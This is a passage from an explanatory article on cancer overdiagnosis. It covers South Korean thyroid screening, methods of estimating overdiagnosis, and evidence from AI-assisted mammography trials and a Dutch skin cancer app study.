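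Overdiagnosis also inflates survival rates. If all 20 people with harmful cancers in the thought experiment died within five years, five-year survival among those flagged by the perfect app could still be 80%. Epidemiologists therefore judge screening by deaths among everyone offered the test and give little weight to survival among those diagnosed.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening program in 1999. The program did not cover the thyroid, but clinics offered cheap thyroid ultrasounds and many healthy people accepted. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports that 25.1% of 2,270 women surveyed in 2014 had been screened for thyroid cancer. The odds of thyroid screening were 2.7 times as high among women who had had a breast ultrasound as among women with no breast screening, so one exam seems to have led to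 the other.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, examined the medical records of 5,796 patients. Age-adjusted new diagnoses rose from 6.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008. The share of patients diagnosed through screening rose from 15% to 56%, and median tumor size fell from 18 millimeters to 8. Tumors under 20 millimeters made up 94.4% of the increase, while cancers that had spread to distant organs hardly became more common.

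*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports on the next few years, using health insurance records that cover the whole population. Its rates are for adults only, so they are not comparable with Park and colleagues'.

| Year | New diagnoses per 100,000 adults | New diagnoses | Patients with surgical complications | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
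|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 46.6 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2009 | 88.7 | 32,480 | 5,654 | 342 |
| 2012 | 115.0 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 63.5 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

Diagnoses nearly tripled and then fell by almost half, while deaths stayed between 322 and 382 in every year of the decade.

About 93% of the diagnosed patients had surgery. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Korean operations, which left 11% of patients with hypoparathyroidism (damage to the small glands that control calcium in the blood) and 2% with a paralyzed vocal cord. Most patients also need thyroid hormone for the rest of their lives. Kang and colleagues counted only complications that needed care more than a month after surgery. Their yearly figures add up to about 55,000 patients with such complications and about 3,500 deaths from the disease over the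 ten years.

The income figures help to rule out other explanations. In 2012, the richest fifth of Korean adults had 148 thyroid cancer diagnoses per 100,000, and the poorest fifth had 85. The richest were about twice as likely to have been screened, and their death rate from thyroid cancer was lower (0.7 per 100,000 against 1.0 in 2011 to 2015). That difference in death rates is weak evidence that screening saves lives, because the rate fell by about 0.3 per 100,000 in both groups between 2006–2010 and 2011–2015, even though the poorest were screened about half as often. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors rarely overdiagnose, richer Koreans had both fewer diagnoses and fewer deaths.

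*Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014) brought the problem wide attention, and some Korean doctors publicly called for limits on screening. Diagnoses, already down slightly from their 2012 peak, then dropped sharply but have since partly recovered. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reports 35,440 new cases in 2023, compared with 3,407 in 1999.

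Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), however, worry that doctors in Korea may now be overlooking dangerous cancers. Their study, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients and grouped them by year of diagnosis. Thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patient-years fell from 1.94 among patients diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018, after screening had declined.

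Much of that rise would have occurred anyway. The rate divides deaths by the number of patients, so it rises when fewer harmless cases are diagnosed, even if no more people die. If diagnoses fell by 45% and all the missing cases were harmless, the rate would rise to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The rest may come from differences in the length of follow-up, which ended in 2019. Patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for two years at most, a period that includes the early deaths of people diagnosed with advanced disease, while patients diagnosed in 2013 were also followed for several later years with fewer deaths. When Kim and colleagues compared deaths within a year of diagnosis, patients from 2015 to 2018 resembled those from 2005 to 2011. Kim and colleagues accept that thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population kept falling into the late 2010s. But their data did not include tumor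 stage, and thyroid cancer can take many years to kill, so the concern deserves longer follow-up.

In Park and colleagues' data, cancers that had spread to nearby tissue or lymph nodes accounted for 61.6% of the increase. Doctors normally regard such spread as a sign of danger, yet deaths did not rise. Small thyroid cancers can evidently reach the lymph nodes without doing harm, so even a tumor's stage does not reliably show which patients were overdiagnosed.

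If the whole increase between 1999 and 2008 was overdiagnosis, 84% of diagnoses in 2008 were overdiagnoses. *Global thyroid cancer incidence trend and age-period-cohort model analysis* cites estimates of 90% for South Korea, 70% for the United States, Italy, France and Australia, and about 50% for Japan and England. It also lists evidence that part of the worldwide increase is real, including a rise in large tumors as well as small ones.

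### Estimating the number of cases

The cleanest way to measure overdiagnosis is a randomized trial with long follow-up. Researchers randomly assign people to screening or no screening and count the cancers diagnosed in each group. The screened group has more at first, partly because screening brings diagnoses forward. After screening stops, the gap narrows as cancers in the unscreened group cause symptoms, and any excess that remains in the screened group is overdiagnosis.

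Suppose a screened group and an unscreened group each have 10,000 women. After ten years of screening, doctors have diagnosed 300 cancers in the screened group, 160 of them through screening, and 240 in the unscreened group. Ten years after screening ends, the totals are 560 and 540. Of the initial 60 extra cases, 40 were due to lead time and 20 were overdiagnosed. Those 20 are 12.5% of the 160 cancers found by screening. A researcher who stopped counting when screening ended would have estimated 37.5%.

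Such trials are slow, and screening after they end can easily bias their estimates of overdiagnosis. If women in the comparison group start having mammograms, some of them will be overdiagnosed too, which shrinks the excess of cancers in the screened group. If the screened women continue having mammograms, some of the remaining excess is lead time, meaning cancers found earlier than they would have been without screening.

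A second method compares trends in diagnoses with trends in deaths across a population. Welch and colleagues did this for US cancers from 1975 to 2015. Lung cancer diagnoses and deaths rose and fell together, about three decades behind smoking, as expected when the amount of disease really changes. For thyroid cancer, kidney cancer and melanoma, diagnoses rose while deaths stayed level, which suggests overdiagnosis. They also tracked cancers that had already spread to distant organs when first found. Because such cancers are hard to overlook, their number should follow the true amount of disease, and it was roughly stable for all three. The method found no overdiagnosis of colorectal cancer, for which diagnoses fell.

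Population studies can also use people without screening as a comparison. For many years, only about 20% of Danes lived where organized breast screening was available. Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark*, compared unadjusted rates in areas with and without screening and found 35% overdiagnosis among women aged 50 to 69. In Norway, Falk, Hofvind and colleagues (2013), in *Overdiagnosis among women attending a population-based mammography screening program*, offset the extra cancers found during screening with the shortfall after women left the program, which removes some of the effect of lead time. However, they compared women who attended with women who never did, and these groups can differ in underlying risk because women choose whether to attend.

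The third method is to model how the disease develops. Ryser and colleagues used records of 35,986 American women aged 50 to 74, who had 82,677 mammograms and 718 breast cancers. Their model has four unknowns: how often cancers begin at each age, what share never progress, how long the others take to cause symptoms, and what share of existing cancers a mammogram detects. If a woman has three clear mammograms and the fourth shows cancer, the cancer may have begun after the third, or earlier exams may have missed it. The researchers accounted for such possibilities across all the women to find the values that best fit the records. They used those values and death rates from other causes to calculate how many detected cancers would never have caused symptoms.

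"Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort" (2022) estimated that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening every two years would be overdiagnosed (range 9.4% to 26.5%). Cancers that would never have progressed accounted for 6.1 percentage points, and cancers in women who would have died of something else first accounted for 9.3.

Different combinations of parameter values can fit such data almost equally well. For instance, many slow cancers could produce nearly the same data as fewer cancers that never progress. Ryser and colleagues checked for this problem, which many earlier modelers had not done. Even so, the share of nonprogressive cancers could be from 0.1% to 14.8%. Half of the women had only one mammogram, and only 73 cancers appeared between screenings, so the records contain little information about how individual cancers develop.

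### Why breast screening estimates differ

Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from 0% to 54%. *Overdiagnosis in cancer* (2010) used randomized trials to estimate that about 25% of cancers detected by mammography were overdiagnosed. A later analysis of a Canadian trial put the figure at 30% of cancers found by screening, and Bleyer and Welch estimated in 2012 from US trends that 31% of all diagnosed breast cancers were overdiagnosed. Earlier models gave lower estimates, between 1% and 12%.

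The two estimates have different denominators. Ryser and colleagues counted cancers found by screening, while Bleyer and Welch counted all breast cancers. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought* reports on a commentary that assumes screening finds 60% of breast cancers. On that assumption, Bleyer and Welch's 31% of all cases equals 52% of those found by screening, and Ryser and colleagues' 15.4% equals about 9% of all cases. The two estimates are therefore further apart on a common scale than they look.

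Researchers also disagree about what counts as a cancer. About 20% of the cancers in Ryser and colleagues' data were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. They cite estimates that 70% to 80% of DCIS never progresses or does so very slowly, which alone would make about 15% of detected cases overdiagnosed. This matches their estimate for all cases, so they suspect that overdiagnosis of invasive cancer, which has grown beyond the ducts, may be uncommon. They had too few cases to test this by modeling the two types separately. A study of the same women that left out DCIS could therefore produce a very low estimate of overdiagnosis.

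The remaining difference comes mostly from method. Studies of excess diagnoses tend to overestimate overdiagnosis unless follow-up is longer than the lead time. Estimates from models depend on what the models assume about the disease. When Ryser and colleagues assumed that every cancer eventually progresses, their estimate dropped to 10.9%.

### Objections to the high estimates

To estimate overdiagnosis from trends, researchers must guess how common breast cancer would have been without screening. Daniel Kopans, a Harvard radiologist, objects chiefly to how they set this baseline. He writes in *New NEJM paper offers rehash on "overdiagnosis"* that Bleyer and Welch assumed an underlying increase of 0.25% a year, although the Connecticut cancer registry shows increases of 1% a year from 1940, long before screening.

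The assumed growth rate can determine whether a study finds any overdiagnosis. Over the 31 years from 1977 to 2008, growth of 0.25% a year raises the expected rate by 8%, and growth of 1% a year raises it by 36%. If the actual rate had risen by 30%, 17% of cancers would count as overdiagnosed under the first assumption, and there would be no excess under the second.

The cancers that had already spread at diagnosis partly support Welch and colleagues. These remained roughly stable, which suggests that the true amount of disease did too. Kopans credits screening for that stability, arguing that advanced cancers would otherwise have increased by 1% a year. But screening would then have had to offset a real increase almost exactly every year. Welch and colleagues call a similar balance between rising disease and better treatment "a remarkable coincidence". The need for such a coincidence makes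 their explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, and a high estimate of overdiagnosis that rests on an extrapolated baseline deserves little confidence.

Kopans also objects that the trend studies had no data on which women had mammograms. This criticism is fair, but it does not apply to Ryser and colleagues, who had each woman's screening record. His argument that nobody has seen an invasive breast cancer found by mammography disappear is weaker. Overdiagnosis does not require a cancer to disappear, and about 60% of the cases in Ryser and colleagues' estimate were cancers still growing when the woman died of something else.

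In *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis*, the thoracic surgeon Grannis (2026) cites failed predictions of overdiagnosis. In 2007, Welch and other doctors suggested that as many as 80% of lung cancers found by CT scans might be overdiagnosed, but a large US trial later found only 1% more lung cancers in the group that had CT scans. The trial compared CT with chest X-rays, so it measured only the excess from CT over X-rays, but an overdiagnosis rate near 80% would still have produced a much larger excess.

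Grannis adds that effective screening should produce more diagnoses at first, followed by fewer deaths, and that deaths from the five cancers most often screened for have fallen since 1990. Lead time does predict an early increase in diagnoses, but it should not keep the rate high forever on its own, and US breast cancer diagnoses settled at a new, higher level. Welch and colleagues cite evidence that better treatment explains most of the fall in breast cancer deaths. The Korean thyroid figures fit Grannis's account badly, since a very large increase in diagnoses had almost no effect on deaths.

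He is more convincing when he notes that doctors can now monitor slow-growing cancers instead of operating at once. Monitoring reduces overtreatment and therefore much of the harm of overdiagnosis, but people are still patients who have to return for regular checks.

A test can be worth using even if it causes some overdiagnosis. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimated 1.25 overdiagnosed women for each breast cancer death avoided by age 85. It cites a European working group's more favorable estimate that screening 1,000 women every two years from about age 50 to 69 prevents seven to nine deaths and overdiagnoses four women. Many women would accept either tradeoff. Korean thyroid screening offered no comparable benefit, and *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomized trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works.

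### Why nobody can identify the patients

Whether a case was overdiagnosed depends on what would have happened without the diagnosis. Once a surgeon removes a tumor, nobody can observe how it would have developed. If the patient is well 20 years later, the operation may have saved her life or may have been unnecessary, and her medical record would look the same either way.

Even if a tumor is left untreated, doctors can't be sure it was overdiagnosed while the patient is alive, because a cancer that has caused no symptoms for ten years may still cause them in the eleventh. They can be sure only when an untreated patient dies of something else without ever having had symptoms from the cancer. Such cases are rare because nearly everyone accepts treatment. Hollingsworth (2019), a breast specialist who notes that overdiagnosis of invasive cancer is highly controversial, points to patients who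 refuse treatment but return for follow-up, because doctors can directly observe how their screen-detected cancers behave. However, these patients are few and may differ from those who accept treatment.

A doctor can still tell a patient how likely overdiagnosis is. In Ryser and colleagues' model, the chance that a cancer found by screening is overdiagnosed rises from 11.5% at age 50 to 23.6% at 74. Ryser told Allegretto that the team hopes to build a calculator that would also account for a woman's health, race and breast density. This would give her a more individual estimate, but a woman told that her chance of overdiagnosis is 24% would still have to decide about surgery without knowing whether her cancer is among the 76% that would have caused symptoms.

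## Whether AI can tell harmful disease from harmless disease

A program that could identify the harmless cancers would make that woman's decision much easier. The dermatologist Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch, one of the researchers who compared US trends in cancer diagnoses and deaths, think the usual way of training classifiers will not produce one. In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019), they warned that such training could increase overdiagnosis instead.

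### Adamson and Welch's argument

They restated the argument for general readers in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. It has four premises:

1. A classifier learns from examples that pathologists have labeled "cancer" or "not cancer".
2. Pathologists disagree about small, early lesions, so some labels are arbitrary.
3. A label describes how tissue looks under a microscope, but patients need to know what it will do.
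4. Software analyzes images faster and more cheaply than people, so doctors will order more tests.

If all four are true, classifiers will repeat the errors in their labels in far more people. They will detect subtler abnormalities, more patients will have biopsies, and pathologists will diagnose cancer in some who would never have had symptoms.

Developers train classifiers on labels of this kind. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes Vara MG, a German program that helps radiologists read mammograms. Its developers trained it on more than two million images, using labels from radiology reports, radiologists' markings and biopsies. They used later screening exams to confirm that the images labeled normal were normal.

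A classifier trained on pathologists' labels learns the errors that most pathologists share more than the errors of individuals. Suppose pathologists examine 1,000 lesions that look alike in photographs and call 400 of them cancer. The classifier learns to give such lesions a score of about 40%, so individual pathologists' mistakes largely cancel out. But if nearly all pathologists mistake some kind of harmless lesion for cancer, the classifier will too.

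### How often pathologists disagree

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists, who each read 60 breast biopsies, with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists agreed with the experts in 96% of readings of invasive cancer and 84% of readings of DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), but in only 48% of readings of atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer).

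Pathologists disagree more about moles. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) asked 187 pathologists to read skin biopsy slides, and asked many of them to read the same slides again at least eight months later.

| Expert panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed with the panel | Pathologists who repeated their own diagnosis |
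|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or slightly abnormal mole | 92% | 77% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| Early invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| More advanced invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The slides included more borderline cases than a laboratory normally receives, and the researchers estimated that an expert panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses in everyday practice. Diagnostic disagreement still matters for self-screening, because screening mostly adds early and borderline cases. If an app sends someone to a dermatologist with a moderately abnormal mole, the diagnosis may differ between pathologists, or change if the same pathologist reads the slide again a year later.

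### What a label leaves out

Even if pathologists agreed perfectly, that would not establish which cancers are dangerous. Adamson and Welch, quoted in Healthcare IT News, define the cancer that matters to doctors as "a tumor destined to cause symptoms", and a slide does not directly show whether a tumor will cause symptoms.

Many cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) never progress. But according to *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, surgeons find invasive cancer that the needle biopsy missed in 20% to 50% of cases. Some women diagnosed with DCIS therefore need no treatment, while others already have invasive cancer.

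### A category for disagreement

Adamson and Welch propose recording the disagreement in the training data. A diverse panel of pathologists would examine every biopsy and sort it into one of three categories: all agree it is cancer, all agree it is not, or they disagree. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, reports that Adamson and Welch want developers to consider this approach before the technology spreads widely. Doctors could then study gentler treatment for people in the middle category, and researchers could learn how such lesions behave. Adamson and Welch also think that these patients should be more optimistic about their prognosis.

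A score of 40% from a classifier trained on one label per lesion does not supply this category, because the score can arise in two ways. Pathologists might agree about every lesion with that score, 40% of which are cancers that look the same as the rest in a photograph. The patient then needs a biopsy, which will give a clear answer. Alternatively, each lesion might divide a panel of pathologists, and a biopsy would not settle the diagnosis. Telling these cases apart requires labels from a panel.

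However, the size of the middle category depends heavily on how many pathologists are on the panel. If each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of calling a lesion cancer, a panel of three will be split 27% of the time and a panel of ten 65% of the time. Recording the share of the panel that voted for cancer would avoid this problem.

The proposal also does little about harmless lesions that every pathologist calls cancer. Most of the small thyroid tumors that Korean doctors found during the screening boom met the accepted definition of cancer, and a panel would presumably have agreed on many of them. Disagreement among pathologists may well be a sign of a better prognosis, but this hypothesis still has to be tested on patients whose outcomes are known.

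### Training on outcomes

AI could in principle reduce overdiagnosis if developers trained it on what later happened to patients, such as whether a cancer spread or killed within ten years, instead of on pathologists' diagnoses. If dangerous cancers look even slightly different from harmless ones, raising such a model's threshold for flagging cancer would spare some people a needless diagnosis.

Training AI to tell harmful disease from harmless disease is hard because doctors treat nearly everyone they diagnose. Suppose surgeons remove 100 early cancers, of which 20 would have killed the patient. Surgery saves 15 of those 20, and the other five die. The records contain five deaths and 95 survivals. A model that learned to predict these outcomes perfectly would give low risk scores to the 80 patients who never needed surgery and to the 15 whom surgery saved. If doctors had left the low-scoring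 cancers untreated, those 15 patients would have died.

The useful quantity is P(harm | image, no treatment), but the records can only be used to estimate P(harm | image, treatment). The two differ most for cancers that are dangerous but curable, the ones screening is meant to find.

Models trained on treated patients can still be useful. *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning on randomized phase III clinical trials* (Esteva et al., 2022) used biopsy images and clinical data from 5,654 men in five trials, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. Its models predicted outcomes such as spread and death better than the standard American risk groups, with a relative improvement of 9% to 15%. That could help a doctor decide who needs more intensive treatment. But all the men had already had a biopsy and been diagnosed, so such a model can reduce overtreatment but not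 overdiagnosis.

To learn what untreated disease does, researchers need patients who go without immediate treatment. The modeling study *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* states that doctors always treat DCIS once they diagnose it, but trials have begun to test monitoring instead. In the American COMET trial, Hwang and colleagues randomly assigned women with low-risk DCIS to standard care, usually surgery, or to regular monitoring. After two years, 5.9% of the standard group and 4.2% of the monitored group had invasive cancer in the same breast. Two years is short for such a slow disease, but longer follow-up of the monitored women would provide the labels that developers lack.

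Older images are another partial source of evidence, because they show lesions before anyone noticed them. *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that AI risk scores rose over time in women who later developed cancer and stayed level in women who did not. A fast rise might indicate a fast-growing cancer. But the scores predict who will get a diagnosis, so a high score for a woman later diagnosed with a harmless cancer counts as correct.

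Studies can measure outcomes other than diagnosis. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women with clear mammograms but high AI risk scores. Women who had an extra MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. This rate is a closer measure of harm than the number of cancers found, but it does not show how many of the cancers found by MRI were harmless.

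### AI in Swedish breast screening

The best direct evidence on whether AI adds to overdiagnosis comes from organized breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported mammogram reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read each exam. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

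Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, an increase of 29%. The AI group had only slightly more women recalled for further tests (1,110 versus 1,027) and nearly the same number of false positives (772 versus 765). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

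Some of the extra cancers were in situ, which rose from 45 to 68, or from 17% to 20% of the total. None of that increase was in low-grade DCIS, the type least likely to progress, and about half was in high-grade DCIS. Hernström and colleagues consider this reassuring. They acknowledge that the extra intermediate-grade cases could add to overdiagnosis, though there were only nine.

The paper's summary gives less prominence to grade 1 invasive cancers, whose cells look most like normal tissue and which tend to grow slowly. The AI group had 100 of these and the standard group had 67, a difference that makes up 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group.

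*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel interprets this as a sign of real benefit, not overdiagnosis. But overdiagnosed cancers are also usually small and confined to the breast, so these features cannot distinguish overdiagnosis from useful early detection.

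Cancers diagnosed after a clear exam are more informative, because fewer women in the AI group should have had one if AI found dangerous cancers earlier. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted these *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Adding them to the cancers found at screening gives the total for each group.

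| | AI group | Standard group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 |
| Total invasive | 345 | 306 | +39 |
| Total in situ | 75 | 49 | +26 |
| Total larger than 20 mm | 82 | 96 | −14 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), caution that the trial was too small to show that AI was better on this measure. It was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. The AI group had 14 fewer large cancers, as one would hope to see from earlier detection, but chance could easily produce that difference.

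After two years, the AI group had 65 more diagnosed cancers than the standard group, with a range of roughly 10 to 120. The two groups were alike at the start, so about as many women in each must have had cancer. Some of the 65 are probably due to lead time, and the matching cancers in the standard group will be found at a later screening. The rest, if any, are overdiagnosed. If all 65 were, they would make up 19% of the cancers found in the AI group, in addition to any overdiagnosis that ordinary screening causes.

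These possibilities also affect the trial's measured sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity as the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so an overdiagnosed cancer raises it. Without the 65 extra cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would be 76.9%, and its advantage would shrink by more than half.

The next screening rounds could help settle the question only if the two groups continue to be screened differently or both return to standard reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI. If the comparison group is also screened with AI, the gap in diagnoses could close even if all 65 extra diagnoses were overdiagnoses.

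### AI in German breast screening

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomized. Eisemann and colleagues analyzed the exams of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use Vara MG, which labels some exams as normal and alerts the radiologist after they clear an exam it rates as highly suspicious. The table compares the results, adjusted for differences between the groups, with MASAI's.

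| Per 1,000 women screened | MASAI, AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, AI | PRAIM, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| In situ | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

PRAIM gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Grade 1 invasive cancers rose by 30%, while grade 3 invasive cancers, the most abnormal, fell by 29%. Of the 204 cancers that radiologists found only because of the software's warnings, 61 (30%) were DCIS, compared with 17% of cancers in the standard group.

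If the estimates of harmless DCIS that Ryser and colleagues cited hold for the extra cases in PRAIM, about one in every 2,200 women screened was diagnosed with harmless DCIS because of AI. Eisemann and colleagues raise the concern about overdiagnosis themselves, but add that some of the extra DCIS might otherwise have appeared later as invasive cancer. They expect two to three years of follow-up to clarify this.

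In PRAIM, some radiologists preferred to use the AI viewer for exams it had labeled normal and their usual software for the others. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4 without it), but after adjustment it was slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that supported their method, but three of the researchers work for Vara, which sells the software. MASAI's comparison is more trustworthy because it used random assignment.

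A still larger study has begun in England, where the National Health Service will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will last three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), which is the usual interval between screening invitations in the UK, so most women would have only one exam in that time. Researchers will need to follow them for longer to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis.

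### Why these results do not apply at home

In both studies, radiologists decided whom to recall, and they often overruled the software. Transpara rated about 1.2% of the MASAI exams as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than half of the 2,233 warnings they saw.

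The software performs much worse without radiologists. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of programs that read mammograms without a radiologist. One study tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 122,969 Norwegian exams. At a threshold of 9, the software found 745 cancers, missed 212 and flagged 11,638 exams of women without cancer.

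That amounts to 95 false alarms per 1,000 exams, compared with 15 in MASAI's AI group. Only 6% of the flagged exams showed cancer, while 30.5% of the women recalled in MASAI had it. Sensitivity was similar, at 78%. The women and the screening programs differed, so the comparison is approximate, but the radiologists evidently removed most of the false alarms while dismissing few cancers. A person using an app at home sees the result without a radiologist reviewing it first.

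Screening programs also control who is tested and how often. MASAI included women whom the Swedish program already invited every 18 to 24 months, and only 172 of about 106,000 declined to take part. Cheaper reading did not lead to more mammograms, so Adamson and Welch's premise about cheap tests did not apply. An app does not limit how many moles its users photograph or how often.

The equipment differs too. All the MASAI exams came from one manufacturer's X-ray machines, whereas phone cameras and lighting vary from one user to the next. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that even at 12 British screening sites, images differed enough from earlier ones that Google's mammography software needed a new threshold. The researchers discovered this because they were monitoring the software's output, but someone whose phone takes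 unusually dark pictures would probably never know if this affected their results.

MASAI also had to show less than a trial of a home test would. Earlier trials had shown that mammography lowers deaths from breast cancer, so MASAI only had to show that AI-supported reading was at least about as good as the standard method. No trial has shown that checking moles with an app lowers deaths from melanoma, so evidence that an app matches a dermatologist would not be enough to show that using it does so.

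The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that screening missed because they could check their list of participants against a cancer registry. A company that sells an app usually learns of a missed melanoma only if the user reports it.

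## What happened when a skin cancer app was offered to the public

Health insurers pay for the visits and operations that follow a warning, so they have some information that an app company lacks. Researchers at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, have used Dutch insurers' records to study SkinVision twice. They first compared people who had used the app with people who had not, then ran a randomized trial called SPOT, which gave some volunteers the app at once and made the others wait a year.

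### A free app for 2.2 million people

In 2019 the insurer CZ offered SkinVision free to 2,213,212 adult customers. About 2% installed it, and 20,777 (0.9%) got a rating for at least one spot. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) followed 18,960 of these users through a year of insurance claims, which are coded by type of diagnosis. The researchers matched each user with three customers who had not used the app but were similar in age, sex, neighborhood, socioeconomic status, number of other illnesses and history of skin cancer.

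The users made 64,128 assessments. The software rated 72% of them low risk and 24% high risk, and could not rate the rest. Dermatologists then reviewed every picture and could send the user a correction within 48 hours. They downgraded a third of the high-risk ratings and upgraded 2.8% of the low-risk ones, so CZ's customers were better protected from the software's mistakes than they would have been without this review.

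| In one year | App users (18,960) | Matched controls (56,880) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for a malignant or premalignant lesion | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Claim for a mole or other benign growth | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Claim for an unrelated skin condition | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Biopsies and excisions by general practitioners, per 1,000 people | 75 | 34 |
| Hospital excisions, per 1,000 people | 55 | 25 |
| Average cost of dermatological care | €64.97 | €43.09 |

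For each extra user with a malignant or premalignant lesion, about three extra users had a claim for something benign. A premalignant lesion is a patch of abnormal skin that may turn into cancer but usually does not.

Smak Gregoor and colleagues added the price of the app to the cost of care and calculated a cost of €2,567 per extra malignant or premalignant lesion detected. Their averages imply that the app cost roughly €15 per user and made up about 40% of the €2,567. The rest was split almost evenly between care for benign lesions and care for malignant and premalignant ones. In their simulation, the cost per extra lesion was still €1,119 with an app that never made a mistake.

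These costs are right only if the app caused the extra diagnoses. But Wakkee, Sangers and Smak Gregoor (2022) point out in *Kunstmatige intelligentie in de zorg voor huidkankerpatiënten* that the controls had the same free offer and didn't use it. People who download a skin cancer app are more likely than those who don't to have a spot that worries them, and insurance records don't capture that. The claims also cover the year after CZ opened access, so some may predate a user's first photograph. If some of the extra lesions would have been found anyway, each one found because of the app cost more than €2,567.

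The similar rates of unrelated skin conditions suggest that app users were not unusually quick to see a dermatologist about skin problems in general, but users may still have been more worried about moles in particular.

### Users who got only low-risk results

The researchers also split the users by the ratings they received and compared each group with its own matched controls.

| Claim in one year | At least one high-risk rating (7,041) | Their controls | Only low-risk ratings (11,919) | Their controls |
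|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesion | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Premalignant lesion | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mole or benign growth | 9.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 1.7% |

Of the users with a high-risk rating, 9.1% had a claim for a malignant or premalignant lesion within the year. This is the closest figure to a positive predictive value from home use, and it is far below the 63% implied by the app's results in the Dutch clinic study. It is a rough estimate because the records miss cancers that general practitioners treated, and some of the claims were probably for lesions the users had not photographed, since almost 6% of the matched controls also had such a claim.

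Users who received only low-risk ratings had twice as much care for benign lesions as their controls, so false alarms don't explain all the extra care. These users accounted for about 218 of the roughly 800 extra people who received such care. About a quarter of the excess would therefore have remained even with better specificity.

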